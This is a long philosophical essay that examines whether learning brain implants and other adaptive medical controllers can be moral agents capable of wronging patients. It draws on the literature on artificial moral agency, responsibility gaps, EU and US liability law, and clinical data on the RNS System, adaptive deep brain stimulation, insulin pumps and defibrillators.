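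Moral understanding is the hardest case for her. She describes it as a set of abilities, including explaining in one's own words why an act is wrong and reaching the right conclusion about a similar but unfamiliar act. People can have this understanding of harms they have never experienced. For example, they can understand why it would be wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though nobody knows what that suffering would be like for the octopus.

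The octopus example works against anyone who thinks that understanding a harm requires having felt that particular harm. But Véliz requires only that one has felt something, and everyone in Semler's examples has. Semler acknowledges this. Because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, she calls her claim somewhat speculative and says that she has at least shifted the burden of proof to the other side. That is reasonable, since Véliz has not fully explained why a single experience of pain would turn knowledge about harm into real understanding, but Semler can't point to a being that has the understanding without the experience.

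Semler describes an agent that feels nothing but can weigh competing reasons, explain what was wrong with its conduct and offer compensation to someone it has harmed. She thinks such an agent could be morally responsible. The implant's controller has none of these abilities, so even if Semler is right that her agent doesn't need consciousness, it doesn't follow that the controller can act wrongly.

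### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser raise a different difficulty in a paper about autonomous weapons. The blog post *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) reconstructs their first argument in three steps:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
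3. So a machine can't exercise moral judgment.

The second step relies on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued that however subtle a set of moral rules is, there will be cases where applying it mechanically seems wrong. The blog post raises more doubt about the first step. With machine learning, programmers don't have to write down moral principles, because the machine can infer its own from a large set of examples. Semler adds that if the problem is codifiability, it concerns how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness.

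Learning only partly removes the problem for an implant. The implant can learn which setting to use on a given evening without a written rule, but a person still has to write the formula that scores its choices. If McDowell is right, a formula that combines brain rhythm, power use and mood will eventually give a high score to something a thoughtful doctor would refuse to do.

Purves and colleagues' second argument would apply even to a machine that made very few mistakes. A human soldier with sound moral judgment might pick the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads what he sees, while an autonomous weapon would do so only 5% of the time. Many people would prefer the weapon. Purves and colleagues reply that it still wouldn't act for the right reasons, because acting for a reason means taking some fact to count in favour of the action, which a machine can't do. They compare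 the weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but is unmoved by moral considerations. They think this is a serious reason against using such weapons, though other considerations could outweigh it.

Suppose a patient faces a similar choice. Her doctor's settings cause an unwelcome mood change on 20% of evenings, while those chosen by a learning implant cause one on only 5%. She would have good grounds for choosing the implant, but its better record wouldn't show that it cared about her mood or had any reason to protect it.

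The argument from right reasons is about whether people should hand certain decisions to machines. It doesn't support the idea that a machine does wrong when it decides badly. If anything, it counts against that idea, because something that can't act for moral reasons also wouldn't meet Semler's threshold for wrongdoing.

### Companies and other minds

Companies seem to be moral agents that feel nothing. When people say that a company acted wrongly in concealing a defect, they may mean more than that particular employees acted wrongly. Semler names Björnsson and Hess among the philosophers who hold that companies can be moral agents without being conscious. Someone who thinks moral agency requires consciousness can reply that a company's members are conscious, and that its moral agency depends on theirs. Semler accepts that this reply is available, so she doesn't rest her argument on companies.

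The reply is particularly strong when the comparison is with an implant. A company can receive a complaint, consider whether it is fair and change its policy, because it has employees who understand what the complaint means. The implant's controller contains nobody with that understanding. The designers and doctors understand what matters to the patient, but they are outside the implant. A group that included them and the implant might well be a moral agent, but the implant would then be only one of the group's instruments.

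Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, finds the comparison with groups more helpful. Many theories of group agency treat a group's beliefs and intentions as functional states that others can interpret as beliefs and intentions. Gudmunsen argues that if this is enough for a group, it is enough for a machine, and that many artificial agents already have intentional states. This would weaken one objection to counting the implant as a moral agent, but functional states that concern only brain rhythms and power use would still have no moral content.

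Gudmunsen also argues against requiring consciousness, in a way that resembles the functionalists' appeal to other minds. The argument is that people can competently recognise moral agents without knowing which other beings are conscious, so consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency. One objection is that people do seem to know that other people are conscious, and another is that a concept can have a condition that is hard to check. Gudmunsen tries to meet both by limiting the argument to non-human beings, whose consciousness is uncertain.

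The narrower version avoids the first objection but loses some of its support. People are good at recognising moral agents among humans, but they disagree about animals, companies and machines, so it is much less clear that they have the competence the argument relies on in those cases.

### Responsive or autonomous

Gudmunsen doesn't require consciousness for moral agency but still concludes that existing machines aren't moral agents. On this account, a moral agent must respond adequately to moral reasons and be generally responsible for what it does. Responsibility requires autonomy, which means more than operating without direct control, as engineers use the word. Gudmunsen argues that artificial agents normally can't be both autonomous and responsive to moral reasons.

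An artificial agent could in principle respond to moral reasons, and Gudmunsen describes an imaginary "moral decision machine" that does. But the machine relies on moral deference, taking its moral views from someone else. People sometimes do this too, such as when someone gives up meat only because a friend she trusts says eating it is wrong. A machine that defers about everything has no moral views of its own. Gudmunsen thinks designed systems generally have a similar problem because their designers have settled too much in advance, though some kinds of design might avoid it.

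Engineers who wanted an implant to respect consent could build in a rule against certain mental effects, but the moral judgment behind the rule would be theirs. They could instead let the controller learn for itself, but they would have written the score it learns from, so they would still be deciding what matters.

A defender of minimal moral agency could drop the autonomy condition, which Gudmunsen includes because responsibility requires it, but the condition of responsiveness to moral reasons would remain. Gudmunsen calls that condition universally accepted, but Floridi and Sanders don't impose it. Dropping both conditions leaves little more than Floridi and Sanders's original definition, which counts cats and lions as moral agents.

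Gudmunsen proposes letting artificial agents evolve, as humans did, so that their responses to moral reasons would be their own and not a designer's. That might one day produce a moral agent, but it is an unlikely way to make a medical device, because doctors would be less willing to connect a controller to a patient's brain the more it developed its own values.

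## The view that the device is a tool and the agents are people

Doctors want a controller to pursue the goals people have set for it, just as anyone wants a tool to do. On the tool view, an implant remains a tool however well it learns, so only people can do wrong with it. Some defenders would say this even of a device that could think and feel, because they think the origin of its behaviour is what matters.

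### Intentions built into an artefact

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argues that computer systems are "moral entities" but not moral agents, and rejects the idea that tools are morally neutral. A designer makes an artefact so that certain inputs will produce certain outputs, so the designer's intentions shape what it does long afterwards. This distinguishes an artefact from a stick, which also responds predictably when someone pushes it but was not designed to.

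If a child dies after stepping on a landmine years after a war, Johnson attributes the explosion to the designer, the mine and the soldiers together, even though nobody intended to kill that child. Her reason is that the designer made the mine explode under pressure and the soldiers chose where to lay it. She says the same of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns which methods work best. Its designer and user may not know exactly how it does this, but in her view that means only that they took a risk, because the program "learns as it was programmed to learn".

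A learning implant fits this description fairly well. Engineers wrote its learning procedure and its score, and a doctor implanted it and switched it on, much as the soldiers laid the mine. The patient fits less clearly. She chose to have the implant for a purpose of her own, as Johnson's users do, but from then on her brain supplies readings whether or not she means it to.

Johnson also tests computers against the standard theory of action. She thinks they meet most of its conditions, since their internal states cause outward events that can help or harm someone. But they lack a mental state she calls an "intending to act", which comes from the agent's freedom. For example, John and Jack might have the same beliefs about Mary and the same desire to stop her, yet only John picks up the gun, because only he formed an intending to act.

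Some computer systems may not be fully deterministic. Johnson replies that we have no way of knowing whether they are free in the way humans are, and she admits that human freedom is somewhat mysterious. This is a weak basis for her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents, because if nobody can tell whether a machine has the relevant kind of freedom, the reasonable position is to leave the matter open.

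Her point about designers and users is stronger, and it counts against Floridi and Sanders. She objects to any level of abstraction that separates a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it, because it makes the machine look independent when it isn't. But dependence on other people doesn't rule out agency. A soldier still acts when he fires, even though an army trained him, armed him and told him where to stand. He differs from the mine because he can understand an order and refuse it. If that is the relevant difference, the tool view depends on the standard account after all.

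### Who supplied the rules?

Hew (2014), in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, offers a test for moral agency that doesn't mention minds. Following a standard AI textbook, Hew counts anything that closes a loop from sensors to effectors without human intervention as an intelligent agent. This includes every closed-loop device, as well as thermostats, mousetraps and the valve that refills a toilet tank. Hew takes it as obvious that a mousetrap deserves no praise or blame, because people supplied all its rules, and applies the same reasoning to other artificial agents whose rules come from people.

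One can trace a device's rules back to whatever supplied them, then to whatever supplied that supplier's rules, and so on. A device may have several suppliers, so there may be several such chains. Hew denies that the device is a moral agent if every chain reaches a human outside the system after a finite number of steps, and assigns all the responsibility to those humans.

With a mousetrap or a fixed-rule implant, the chain reaches people at S₁, but with a bandit controller it reaches them at S₂. S₀ is the part that currently favours 130 pulses a second, S₁ is the learning procedure that produced this preference, and S₂ is the engineers who wrote the procedure. The controller changes which settings it favours, but it never changes how it learns. Hew applies the same reasoning to evolutionary computing, in which a programmer specifies how candidate solutions multiply and which survive. Evolving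 an artificial agent, as Gudmunsen suggests, would therefore not be enough to pass Hew's test.

Hew argues that a person's responsibility for a device does not fade as the chain of machines between them gets longer. Hew's example is a mousetrap built by a machine, which was built by another machine, and so on back to a person. The mousetrap is the same as one made by hand, so it would be odd if the extra machines relieved anyone of responsibility for it.

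A system could escape the test only by rewriting the procedures by which it changes its rules until nothing that people supplied remained. In 2014 Hew considered this beyond foreseeable technology. That forecast looks less secure now that AI systems write a lot of software and could write an implant's learning procedure. But that alone would only add a step between people and the implant. The AI would also have to replace the procedures that produced it.

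The test gives odd results in other cases. Hew stipulates that an adult in her right mind is among the suppliers of her own rules, so at least one chain never leaves her. But she didn't design the brain mechanisms by which she learns. If those mechanisms count as rules, her chain runs back through evolution and never reaches a human designer, so she still passes. An implant that formed by a freak accident would pass for the same reason, even if it were identical to one from a factory. Hew could answer that the test only identifies things that aren't moral agents, so passing doesn't make something one, but it is still strange for two identical implants to get different results.

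Hew defines a moral agent as something worthy of praise or blame. If his argument works, the implant is not responsible for its behaviour. Tesink and colleagues can accept that, because they separate infringing a right from being responsible for the infringement.

### A history of programming

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) argue that robots might not be responsible even if they had consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their values, because of how they would have acquired those capacities. Critics of machine responsibility usually point to a capacity that robots lack, and engineers reply that they will add it to a later model. That reply doesn't work against Hakli and Mäkelä, whose argument doesn't depend on a missing capacity.

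They rely on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is equally talented, but years of careful thought have led her to value many other things more than philosophy. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to make Beth's values match Ann's. Afterwards Beth works just as hard as Ann, enjoys it just as much and endorses her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they are now alike in every relevant psychological respect.

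Hakli and Mäkelä think an engineered robot is more like Beth than like Ann. Learning doesn't change this, because a robot needs a goal before it can learn anything, and in reinforcement learning that goal is a reward function that someone else wrote and the robot can't discard. They contrast this with a soldier's son who grows up with his father's values, becomes a mercenary, is appalled by what he has done and becomes a peace activist. An implant can't reject the score it optimizes the way the son rejects his father's values.

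A standard objection is that genes and upbringing program people too. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that only some kinds of outside influence, such as brainwashing, undermine autonomy, and they think engineering is one of them. They defend the conclusion again in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) and also consider whether people and robots could together form a responsible agent.

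The comparison with Beth is not entirely convincing, because much of what is disturbing about her case is that the dean destroyed values she already had, and a new robot has none to destroy. Mele extends the idea to an agent whom a devil creates with fixed values, but intuitions about that case are much less firm. In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) argues that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility, though such agents are harder to design under some theories than others.

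Hakli and Mäkelä's argument, even if correct, is only about responsibility. Suppose the brainwashers had also made Beth inclined to plagiarize, and she copied a student's work. The dean might deserve all the blame, but Beth would still have wronged the student. So someone with a manipulated history can wrong another person without being to blame. One could object that Beth understands what plagiarism is, while an implant has no such understanding, but that objection again comes from the standard account.

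### The designer's choice of autonomy

Kellmeyer and colleagues themselves mention one of the best arguments for the tool view, which is that the engineer decides how much decision-making to build into an implant. They call this the "meta-autonomy" of design, and note that one could argue the engineer therefore remains accountable however autonomous the implant is.

The engineer chooses how much the controller can do on its own. The engineer could let it adjust only the frequency of stimulation, within a narrow range, or also let it choose among brain regions. The controller could act at once or wait for a doctor's approval. Tesink and colleagues point out that waiting could be harmful when an implant has to stop a seizure. That is a good reason not to require approval for every pulse, but an engineer could still let the device use familiar settings immediately and require approval for new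 kinds of stimulation.

Kellmeyer and colleagues say that the point about meta-autonomy has no implications for their thesis. Yet they also report an "accountability gap" when people hand decisions to an autonomous system. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because if the engineer stays accountable regardless of the system's autonomy, there is no such gap. They may mean that it is hard to say which person is accountable. If an implant misses a seizure and someone is hurt, they ask whether the patient, the programmer, the company or the regulator that authorised the implant would go to court.

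A design can also shift accountability onto the patient. In one of their examples, a display like a traffic light turns red when a seizure is likely. A patient who sees the red light and keeps riding her bicycle may be accountable for the crash, whereas one whose implant works silently is not. They favour informing patients because it gives patients more control, but a company could also reduce its own share of the blame by adding a warning light.

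In *Between Hammer and Terminator*, Sileno and Zurek (2023) describe a similar division, in which a machine can apply a standard for evaluating actions while a designer chooses the standard. They think a machine would reason like a moral agent only if it both chose and applied the standard. A controller that gives low scores to unwanted mood changes applies a standard, but people decided that mood should count and how much. On this account, the controller's owners can say whose morality it is using.

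### Responsibility gaps

The main practical argument for calling devices agents is that otherwise nobody is responsible for some harms. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers and operators of learning machines can't predict what the machines will do, and so can't be responsible for it. The machine can't be responsible either, which leaves a "responsibility gap". In 2016 John Danaher described a related "retribution gap". When a robot causes harm, people may want to punish someone and find nobody who deserves it.

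Hew accepts that learning machines can be unpredictable but, like Johnson, answers that people are responsible for choosing to build or use something unpredictable. This is right when those people were careless. If a company sold an implant that could stimulate the brain's reward circuits and had never tested what would happen, its ignorance would hardly be an excuse.

The harder case is one in which the implant causes a rare and unpleasant change of mood even though the engineers tested it thoroughly, the doctor monitored it, and the patient understood the risk. Perhaps nobody is to blame, since reasonable risks sometimes turn out badly, with or without machine learning. A well-tested drug can also cause a rare reaction, and nobody concludes that the drug is a moral agent.

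Calling the implant a minimal moral agent wouldn't fill the responsibility gap, because by definition a minimal moral agent isn't open to blame. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, argue that this kind of view actually creates a gap. When nobody was careless, a patient harmed by a mere tool has suffered a misfortune, but if the implant is a minimal moral agent, she has suffered a wrong for which nobody is to blame.

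There are other ways to deal with the gap. In a proposal Hew describes, Champagne and Tonkens would have a person of high standing accept responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does, in return for social prestige. A senior surgeon might do this for a hospital's implants. Patients would then have someone to complain to, but Behdadi and Munthe doubt this could settle who deserves blame. If someone else is to blame for an act, a volunteer can't change that by offering to take the blame. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats responsibility as a role that people and artificial agents share within a larger system. That might help an organisation assign tasks, but an implant can't do everything the role normally involves, such as answering a complaint.

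### Explaining behaviour and finding the source

Tesink and colleagues collect two further practical reasons for the label. The first is that it helps explain what the device does. After months of learning, an implant may behave in ways that no one's plan explains. They cite Fossa, whose own view is more mixed, for the idea that treating such a device as a moral agent clarifies how it selects and updates its policies, and that calling it a tool can mislead people about where the important decision occurs.

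Those who consider the device a minimal moral agent are right that human intentions don't explain every pulse. If an implant raises its current at three in the morning, the useful explanation refers to its recent readings and the averages it has stored. But an engineer can give this explanation without moral terms, and the designers' intentions still explain why the implant was comparing those averages at all.

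The second reason is that treating the implant as a moral agent may direct attention to it. Tesink and colleagues cite a 2013 work by Floridi to argue that treating a system this way can be practical when it helps people understand and govern the system's effects. Investigators who think of the implant as the source of a harm may examine what it had learned instead of looking for a doctor who pressed the wrong button. This is sensible, especially in hospitals where staff fear being blamed for a machine's behaviour. But people can deal with the source of a harm without calling it a moral agent, as with Floridi and Sanders's river.

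The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks such labels do harm. She has argued since 2010 that treating robots as if they were people leads to bad decisions about who is responsible. Visala also worries that if a system could be responsible for its own actions, its makers, users and programmers could, in the worst case, all avoid responsibility. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would make them responsible for repairing damage they cause. The Commission never proposed it. Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected that people could use such a status to protect themselves from liability.

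Johnson adds that people who see computers as independent agents will come to think that technology develops by itself and will stop trying to influence its design. With an implant, people might accept an unwanted mood change as the device's decision when a different score would have prevented it.

Defenders of minimal moral agency can reply that they never said the implant was responsible, and that several parties can share in one wrong. This answers Bryson in theory, but the distinction between agency and responsibility is easy to lose in practice. A company's lawyer could quote the statement that "the device infringed the patient's rights" and leave out the philosophy that follows. That risk is a good reason to use the label carefully, but it isn't evidence that the label is false.

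### Who pays when an implant does harm

In 2016 Kellmeyer and colleagues called liability for implanted defibrillators "largely unresolved". It has since become clearer in the European Union. Under a 1985 directive, a person injured by a defective product can already claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was at fault. The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024, but it covers only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. At the start of December 2026, the older rules still govern the implants patients have.

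Several of the new rules could have been written with learning implants in mind:

- Software counts as a product, whether or not it comes inside a device.
- A court that is deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning after sale.
- Compensation covers medically recognised damage to psychological health.
- If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects too difficult to prove, the court can presume them, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

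The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This is almost the opposite of Matthias's argument. Manufacturers still have some defences, and in many cases they can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

The revised directive doesn't cover claims that a doctor or hospital was negligent, which national law still governs. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made it easier to prove a link between someone's fault and what an AI system did. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

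American patients may have a harder time suing device makers. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval blocks many state-law claims against the makers of devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. The RNS System passed that review, so a patient injured by it could have nobody to sue, even though no court has ever called the implant an agent.

None of these laws treats the implant as a defendant, which fits the tool view, but the reason is mostly practical: an implant has no money and a company does. Employers often have to pay for harm that their employees cause at work, and this doesn't imply that the employees aren't moral agents. A court's accepting a claim against a device wouldn't prove much either, since maritime law allows people to sue a ship even though nobody thinks the ship has done wrong.

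A spell of unwanted euphoria could also infringe a patient's mental rights without entitling the patient to compensation under the directive, because it might not count as damage if it leaves no medically recognised injury.

### A question about practices

Behdadi and Munthe would ask how far artificial systems should take part in practices such as holding someone responsible, instead of asking what makes something a moral agent. The answer would depend on ethical considerations, including how valuable a machine's work is, what harm it might do and how working with it would change the way people treat one another.

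This approach suits hospitals because it allows different answers for different practices. Staff could list an implant as the source of an event in an incident report and review what it had learned, as they might review a colleague's decisions. Asking it for an apology would be pointless. A consent form could list the kinds of stimulation the implant may begin on its own and name the person who will be accountable for them. People who disagree about moral agency could agree on all of this.

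Behdadi and Munthe acknowledge a "demarcation problem". A rule strict enough to exclude machines from a practice may also exclude some people who belong in it, and loosening the rule to include all those people may let in machines that don't belong. For example, a rule that only beings with moral concepts can take part in blame and correction would exclude a bandit controller, but also toddlers, whom adults correct partly so that they will acquire those concepts. One could include toddlers because they will learn, but then we would be treating a toddler and a controller differently because of what each can become, which is close to the kind of question Behdadi and Munthe wanted to set aside.

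Their approach also doesn't solve the problem about mental rights. Suppose a hospital has sensible rules and everyone has followed them, but an implant still changes a patient's mood in a way she never agreed to. The rules can determine who must switch it off, who must tell her and who must pay, but not whether she was wronged or merely unlucky, because that depends on whether her right holds against the implant.

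## Whether real devices meet the criteria

On Floridi and Sanders's account, an implant that changes a patient's mood without her consent can wrong her only if it learns. Tesink and colleagues expect closed-loop brain devices to use adaptive machine learning "in the future", but do not claim that patients already have such implants. Their main example is an imaginary woman, patient X, who has an implant for depression. Her doctors meant it to act on the same serotonin-related circuits as her antidepressants, but after several months of learning, it starts stimulating her brain's reward circuitry instead. The depressive episode passes, but she becomes euphoric and impulsive.

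Judging how close a real device comes to meeting the criteria requires knowing what it senses, what rule sets its output, who sets the limits, and what changes as the patient uses it.

### The seizure implant

The RNS System records and stimulates through two leads with four electrodes each. NeuroPace's *RNS System Programming Manual* (2026) describes several kinds of detector. One uses line length, as the Hangzhou implant does, but compares the last few seconds of the signal with a moving baseline drawn from the last minute or two. It registers an event when the recent activity exceeds the baseline by a percentage a clinician has chosen.

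Suppose the implant stimulates when recent activity exceeds the baseline by more than 50%. If the baseline is 100, activity of 160 triggers stimulation. If the baseline rises to 120, the threshold rises to 180, and activity of 160 no longer triggers stimulation. This resembles learning only a little, because the implant is still making the same comparison. The baseline reflects only the last couple of minutes of activity and doesn't record whether stimulation helped.

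The implant checks whether the abnormal activity has stopped. A clinician can program a sequence of up to five therapies, and if the first doesn't end the activity, the implant delivers the second, and so on. But it starts each new episode with the first therapy, even if that therapy has failed 500 times in a row and the second has always worked.

Clinicians also set the maximum number of episodes the implant may treat in a day, and NeuroPace recommends a visit about every three months to review the settings. Retuning a detector could considerably change how many events it counts, so *Epileptiform Activity and Seizure Risk Follow Long‐Term Non‐Linear Attractor Dynamics*, which analyses hourly event counts from 20 RNS patients, standardises the counts separately for each period between visits.

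The manual also lists an "Adaptive Therapy" option, which adjusts the pulse frequency to the frequency of the abnormal activity. With one setting, activity at 20 cycles a second produces 20 pulses a second, and with another it produces 40. The option is off by default, and only four patients (2%) used it in the main trial. It is adaptive only in the clinical sense, because the device does not change the relation the clinician set between the two frequencies.

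The RNS System involves AI, but not in the implant's control of stimulation. An "AI-powered" tool on the manufacturer's website picks out recordings that a clinician may want to review. *Using vision transformers for electrographic seizure classification to aid physician review* describes a model for a similar purpose, trained and tested on data from 274 patients. Such tools can affect stimulation only if a clinician changes a setting because of them.

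The trial results might make it seem that the implant learns. *Clinical trials of surgical neuromodulation therapies for epilepsy* describes the main trial, in which 191 adults received the implant and researchers randomly assigned about half of them to 12 weeks of stimulation. Neither patients nor assessors knew who was in which group. Martha Morrell and colleagues reported in 2011 that seizures fell by about 38% with stimulation and 17% without it. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* reports that a later study of 324 patients found a median reduction of 82% after three years.

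The two figures come from different patients, and the later study had no control group, so one can't read them as a single trend. Even if the treatment does work better over time, the controller itself doesn't improve. Doctors retune it, and months of stimulation may gradually change the brain. Doctors also now often set the implant to respond to abnormal activity between seizures.

The best-known closed-loop brain implant has no autonomy by Kellmeyer and colleagues' own standard, because people have set in advance how it responds to each pattern of brain activity.

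### Adaptive deep brain stimulation

The FDA approved Medtronic's adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease on 20 February 2025. Some patients already had implants with the feature switched off. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025), a clinician can enable it without physically changing the implant, so an open-loop device can become a closed-loop one during an office visit.

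The implant measures the strength of brain rhythms between 8 and 30 cycles a second. It has two modes:

- **Single threshold.** The current rises when the rhythm is above the threshold and falls when it is below.
- **Dual threshold.** The current rises above an upper threshold, falls below a lower one and stays constant in between.

The single-threshold mode is designed for quick changes. *Could adaptive deep brain stimulation treat freezing of gait in Parkinson's disease?* describes typical settings in which the current starts to change 200 to 500 milliseconds after the rhythm crosses the threshold, and notes that the threshold depends on the clinician's subjective judgment. In dual-threshold mode, a clinician can make the implant wait up to six minutes. In both modes, the clinician must set a minimum and maximum current. The patient can pause the adaptive mode, which returns the implant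 to a constant current.

In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) followed eight patients who tried the dual-threshold mode. For those who stayed on it, the gap between the minimum and maximum current averaged only 0.58 mA. Where the adaptive and constant settings were directly comparable, the limits averaged 1.71 and 2.28 mA, and the constant current had been 2.04 mA. Energy delivered varies with the square of the current if nothing else changes, so the controller could deliver from about 30% less to 25% more energy than constant stimulation, but it could not change which part of the brain was stimulated.

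Making the controller useful took an average of 7.8 programming visits per patient. At the first follow-up, the current was stuck at its minimum or maximum in 6 of the 16 brain hemispheres because the thresholds didn't suit the patient's brain activity. In one patient, the doctors replaced thresholds of 110 and 270 with 250 and 500. In three hemispheres, the rhythm also drifted over several days until the thresholds no longer worked. A learning controller might have corrected for this, but these implants kept using the old thresholds until a doctor changed them.

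One patient's implant also raised the current when the patient walked, because movement produced electrical noise that the implant registered as a stronger rhythm. Involuntary movements can cause the same error, which could be worse because more current can cause more involuntary movement and so more noise. The doctors took readings from the less noisy side of the brain, lowered the maximum current and made the implant wait 3.6 seconds before responding.

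Patients rated their overall well-being at 6.73 with adaptive stimulation, compared with 5.92 before, and six of the eight chose to keep it. The patients knew which kind of stimulation they were getting, so expectations may explain some of the improvement.

The trial behind the American approval was larger but also unblinded in this respect. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports on 68 participants who were already doing well on constant stimulation. Those who tolerated both adaptive modes spent 30 days on each, without knowing which mode they were on. The main goal was only to avoid losing two or more hours a day of good symptom control compared with constant stimulation. With dual thresholds 91% met this goal, and with a single threshold 79% did.

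The researchers changed that cutoff after the fact. The FDA considered the new one stricter, but noted that the change ruled out a formal confirmatory test. The main analysis of each mode also excluded patients who found that mode unacceptable. The trial is reasonable evidence that adaptive stimulation works about as well as constant stimulation for people who tolerate it, but much weaker evidence that it works better.

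Of the 66 clinical studies that Haag and colleagues reviewed, 20 tested closed-loop deep brain stimulation. None of those 20 had more than 18 participants, but this is still far more evidence than there was before.

Experimental versions can be more elaborate without learning during use. *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease* describes a trial of stimulation timed to a patient's steps, in which the current rose or fell as the opposite leg swung forward. The researchers tuned the threshold and the rate of change at set-up, and kept the current between 50% and 100% of the patient's usual level.

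Fixed-rule stimulation can still affect the mind. The FDA lists euphoria, disinhibition and aggression among the possible side effects of deep brain stimulation, and says the risks are the same whether it is adaptive or constant. A patient could therefore have an experience much like X's with an implant that doesn't learn.

### Insulin pumps and defibrillators

The controllers that change most during everyday use are in devices outside the brain, such as automated insulin pumps. These pumps receive a glucose reading about every five minutes. A widely used system, Tandem's Control-IQ, predicts the user's glucose 30 minutes ahead. In its standard mode, it increases background insulin if the prediction is above 160 mg/dL, reduces it below 112.5 and stops it below 70. Tandem chose these numbers, while the user and doctor enter settings such as how much insulin to give for a certain amount of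 carbohydrate.

Other pumps revise more of the rule themselves. The Omnipod 5 updates its baseline rate of insulin each time the user puts on a new pump, usually every three days, based on the user's recent insulin needs. The iLet Bionic Pancreas goes further, starting with only the user's body weight. At mealtimes the user indicates whether the meal is a usual size, larger or smaller, without counting carbohydrates. The pump then adjusts its doses for later meals based on how much insulin earlier ones needed.

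US regulators cleared the iLet in May 2023, after a 13-week trial with 326 participants that the Bionic Pancreas Research Group published in 2022. Average glycated haemoglobin, a measure of long-term glucose levels, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% in people using the pump and stayed at 7.7% in those who continued their usual care. The trial compared the whole system with usual care, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the device's learning. But the device learned in people's homes, without a doctor approving each change.

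The iLet is therefore a learning controller in the full sense, and it can do serious harm, because too much insulin can cause confusion or unconsciousness. It is interactive and adaptable, and no one directs each dose. On Floridi and Sanders's account, and on the definition that Tesink and colleagues use, it seems to be a moral agent already. Anyone who accepts those accounts should be willing to say that a pump can wrong its user. Finding it absurd to call the pump a moral agent is a reason to doubt them. But the pump cannot choose its own glucose target. The user can choose among three, and the people who make and prescribe the pump still decide what counts as success.

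An implanted defibrillator usually changes much less. It measures the time between heartbeats, and if the heart beats too fast for too long, it tries to restore a normal rhythm with rapid pacing or a shock. A doctor sets the heart rates that count as too fast, how long the device waits and the order of treatments.

Those settings strongly affect how patients fare. In a trial published in 2012, Arthur Moss and colleagues randomly assigned 1,500 patients to different settings. With conventional settings, which could trigger treatment at 170 beats a minute, 20% of patients received at least one treatment they didn't need over an average of 1.4 years. When the devices were set to treat only rates of 200 or more, 4% did, and fewer patients died. The researchers produced this improvement by changing a few numbers, without the devices learning anything.

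Some defibrillators, however, have a rudimentary form of learning. Many of Medtronic's models offer a "Smart Mode", which cancels a pacing treatment after it has failed in four consecutive episodes. The next time, the device goes straight to the following treatment. The seizure implant doesn't cancel failed therapies in its sequence this way. Cancelling a treatment because it failed is enough to make the defibrillator a learning controller.

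Smart Mode needs only a counter, and nobody would call it AI. A doctor who turns it on knows exactly what it may do. If such a simple mechanism counts as adaptable, adaptability can't be what makes a device's behaviour so hard to trace to people that the device itself has to be the wrongdoer. That argument needs a controller with a much wider range of possible actions, and the evidence on such controllers comes mainly from research.

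### Learning controllers tried on people's brains

Researchers have let algorithms search for good brain stimulation settings in people, but mostly under supervision. In *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression*, Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues (2022) tested one such algorithm in 15 patients with Parkinson's disease or essential tremor. Each patient wore a smartwatch that measured tremor, and the algorithm chose the next setting to try.

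It used Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best option with few trials. The algorithm keeps an estimate of how well each setting will work and how uncertain that estimate is. It then tries a setting whose estimate is promising or uncertain, and updates its estimates with the result. If 2 mA had reduced tremor well and 1 mA hadn't, for example, it might try 2.5 mA next rather than 1.1 mA.

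The algorithm needed about 15 trials per patient when a clinician had set the maximum safe current, and about 18 when it had to find a safe maximum itself. The settings it found suppressed tremor about as well as those that clinicians had chosen earlier. The algorithm did learn from the effects of stimulation on a person, but only in a set-up session, where it did the job of a clinician who programs the implant. It did not keep changing the settings during the patient's daily life.

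Gao, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) came closer to the kind of controller philosophers have in mind. In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, they used reinforcement learning to train controllers that adjust the current from moment to moment, and tested them on four patients during monthly clinic visits. The controllers managed symptoms about as well as constant stimulation while using significantly less energy.

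"Offline" means the controllers learned from recordings of past sessions, not from the stimulation they were delivering. The researchers also used old data to estimate how well a controller would perform before trying it on anyone. These precautions are sensible because reinforcement learning normally involves trying actions that may turn out badly. While a patient was using a controller, it applied a fixed rule. On Butlin's view, the controller might still be an agent because of how it acquired that rule, but Semler's argument about AlphaZero counts against its being one.

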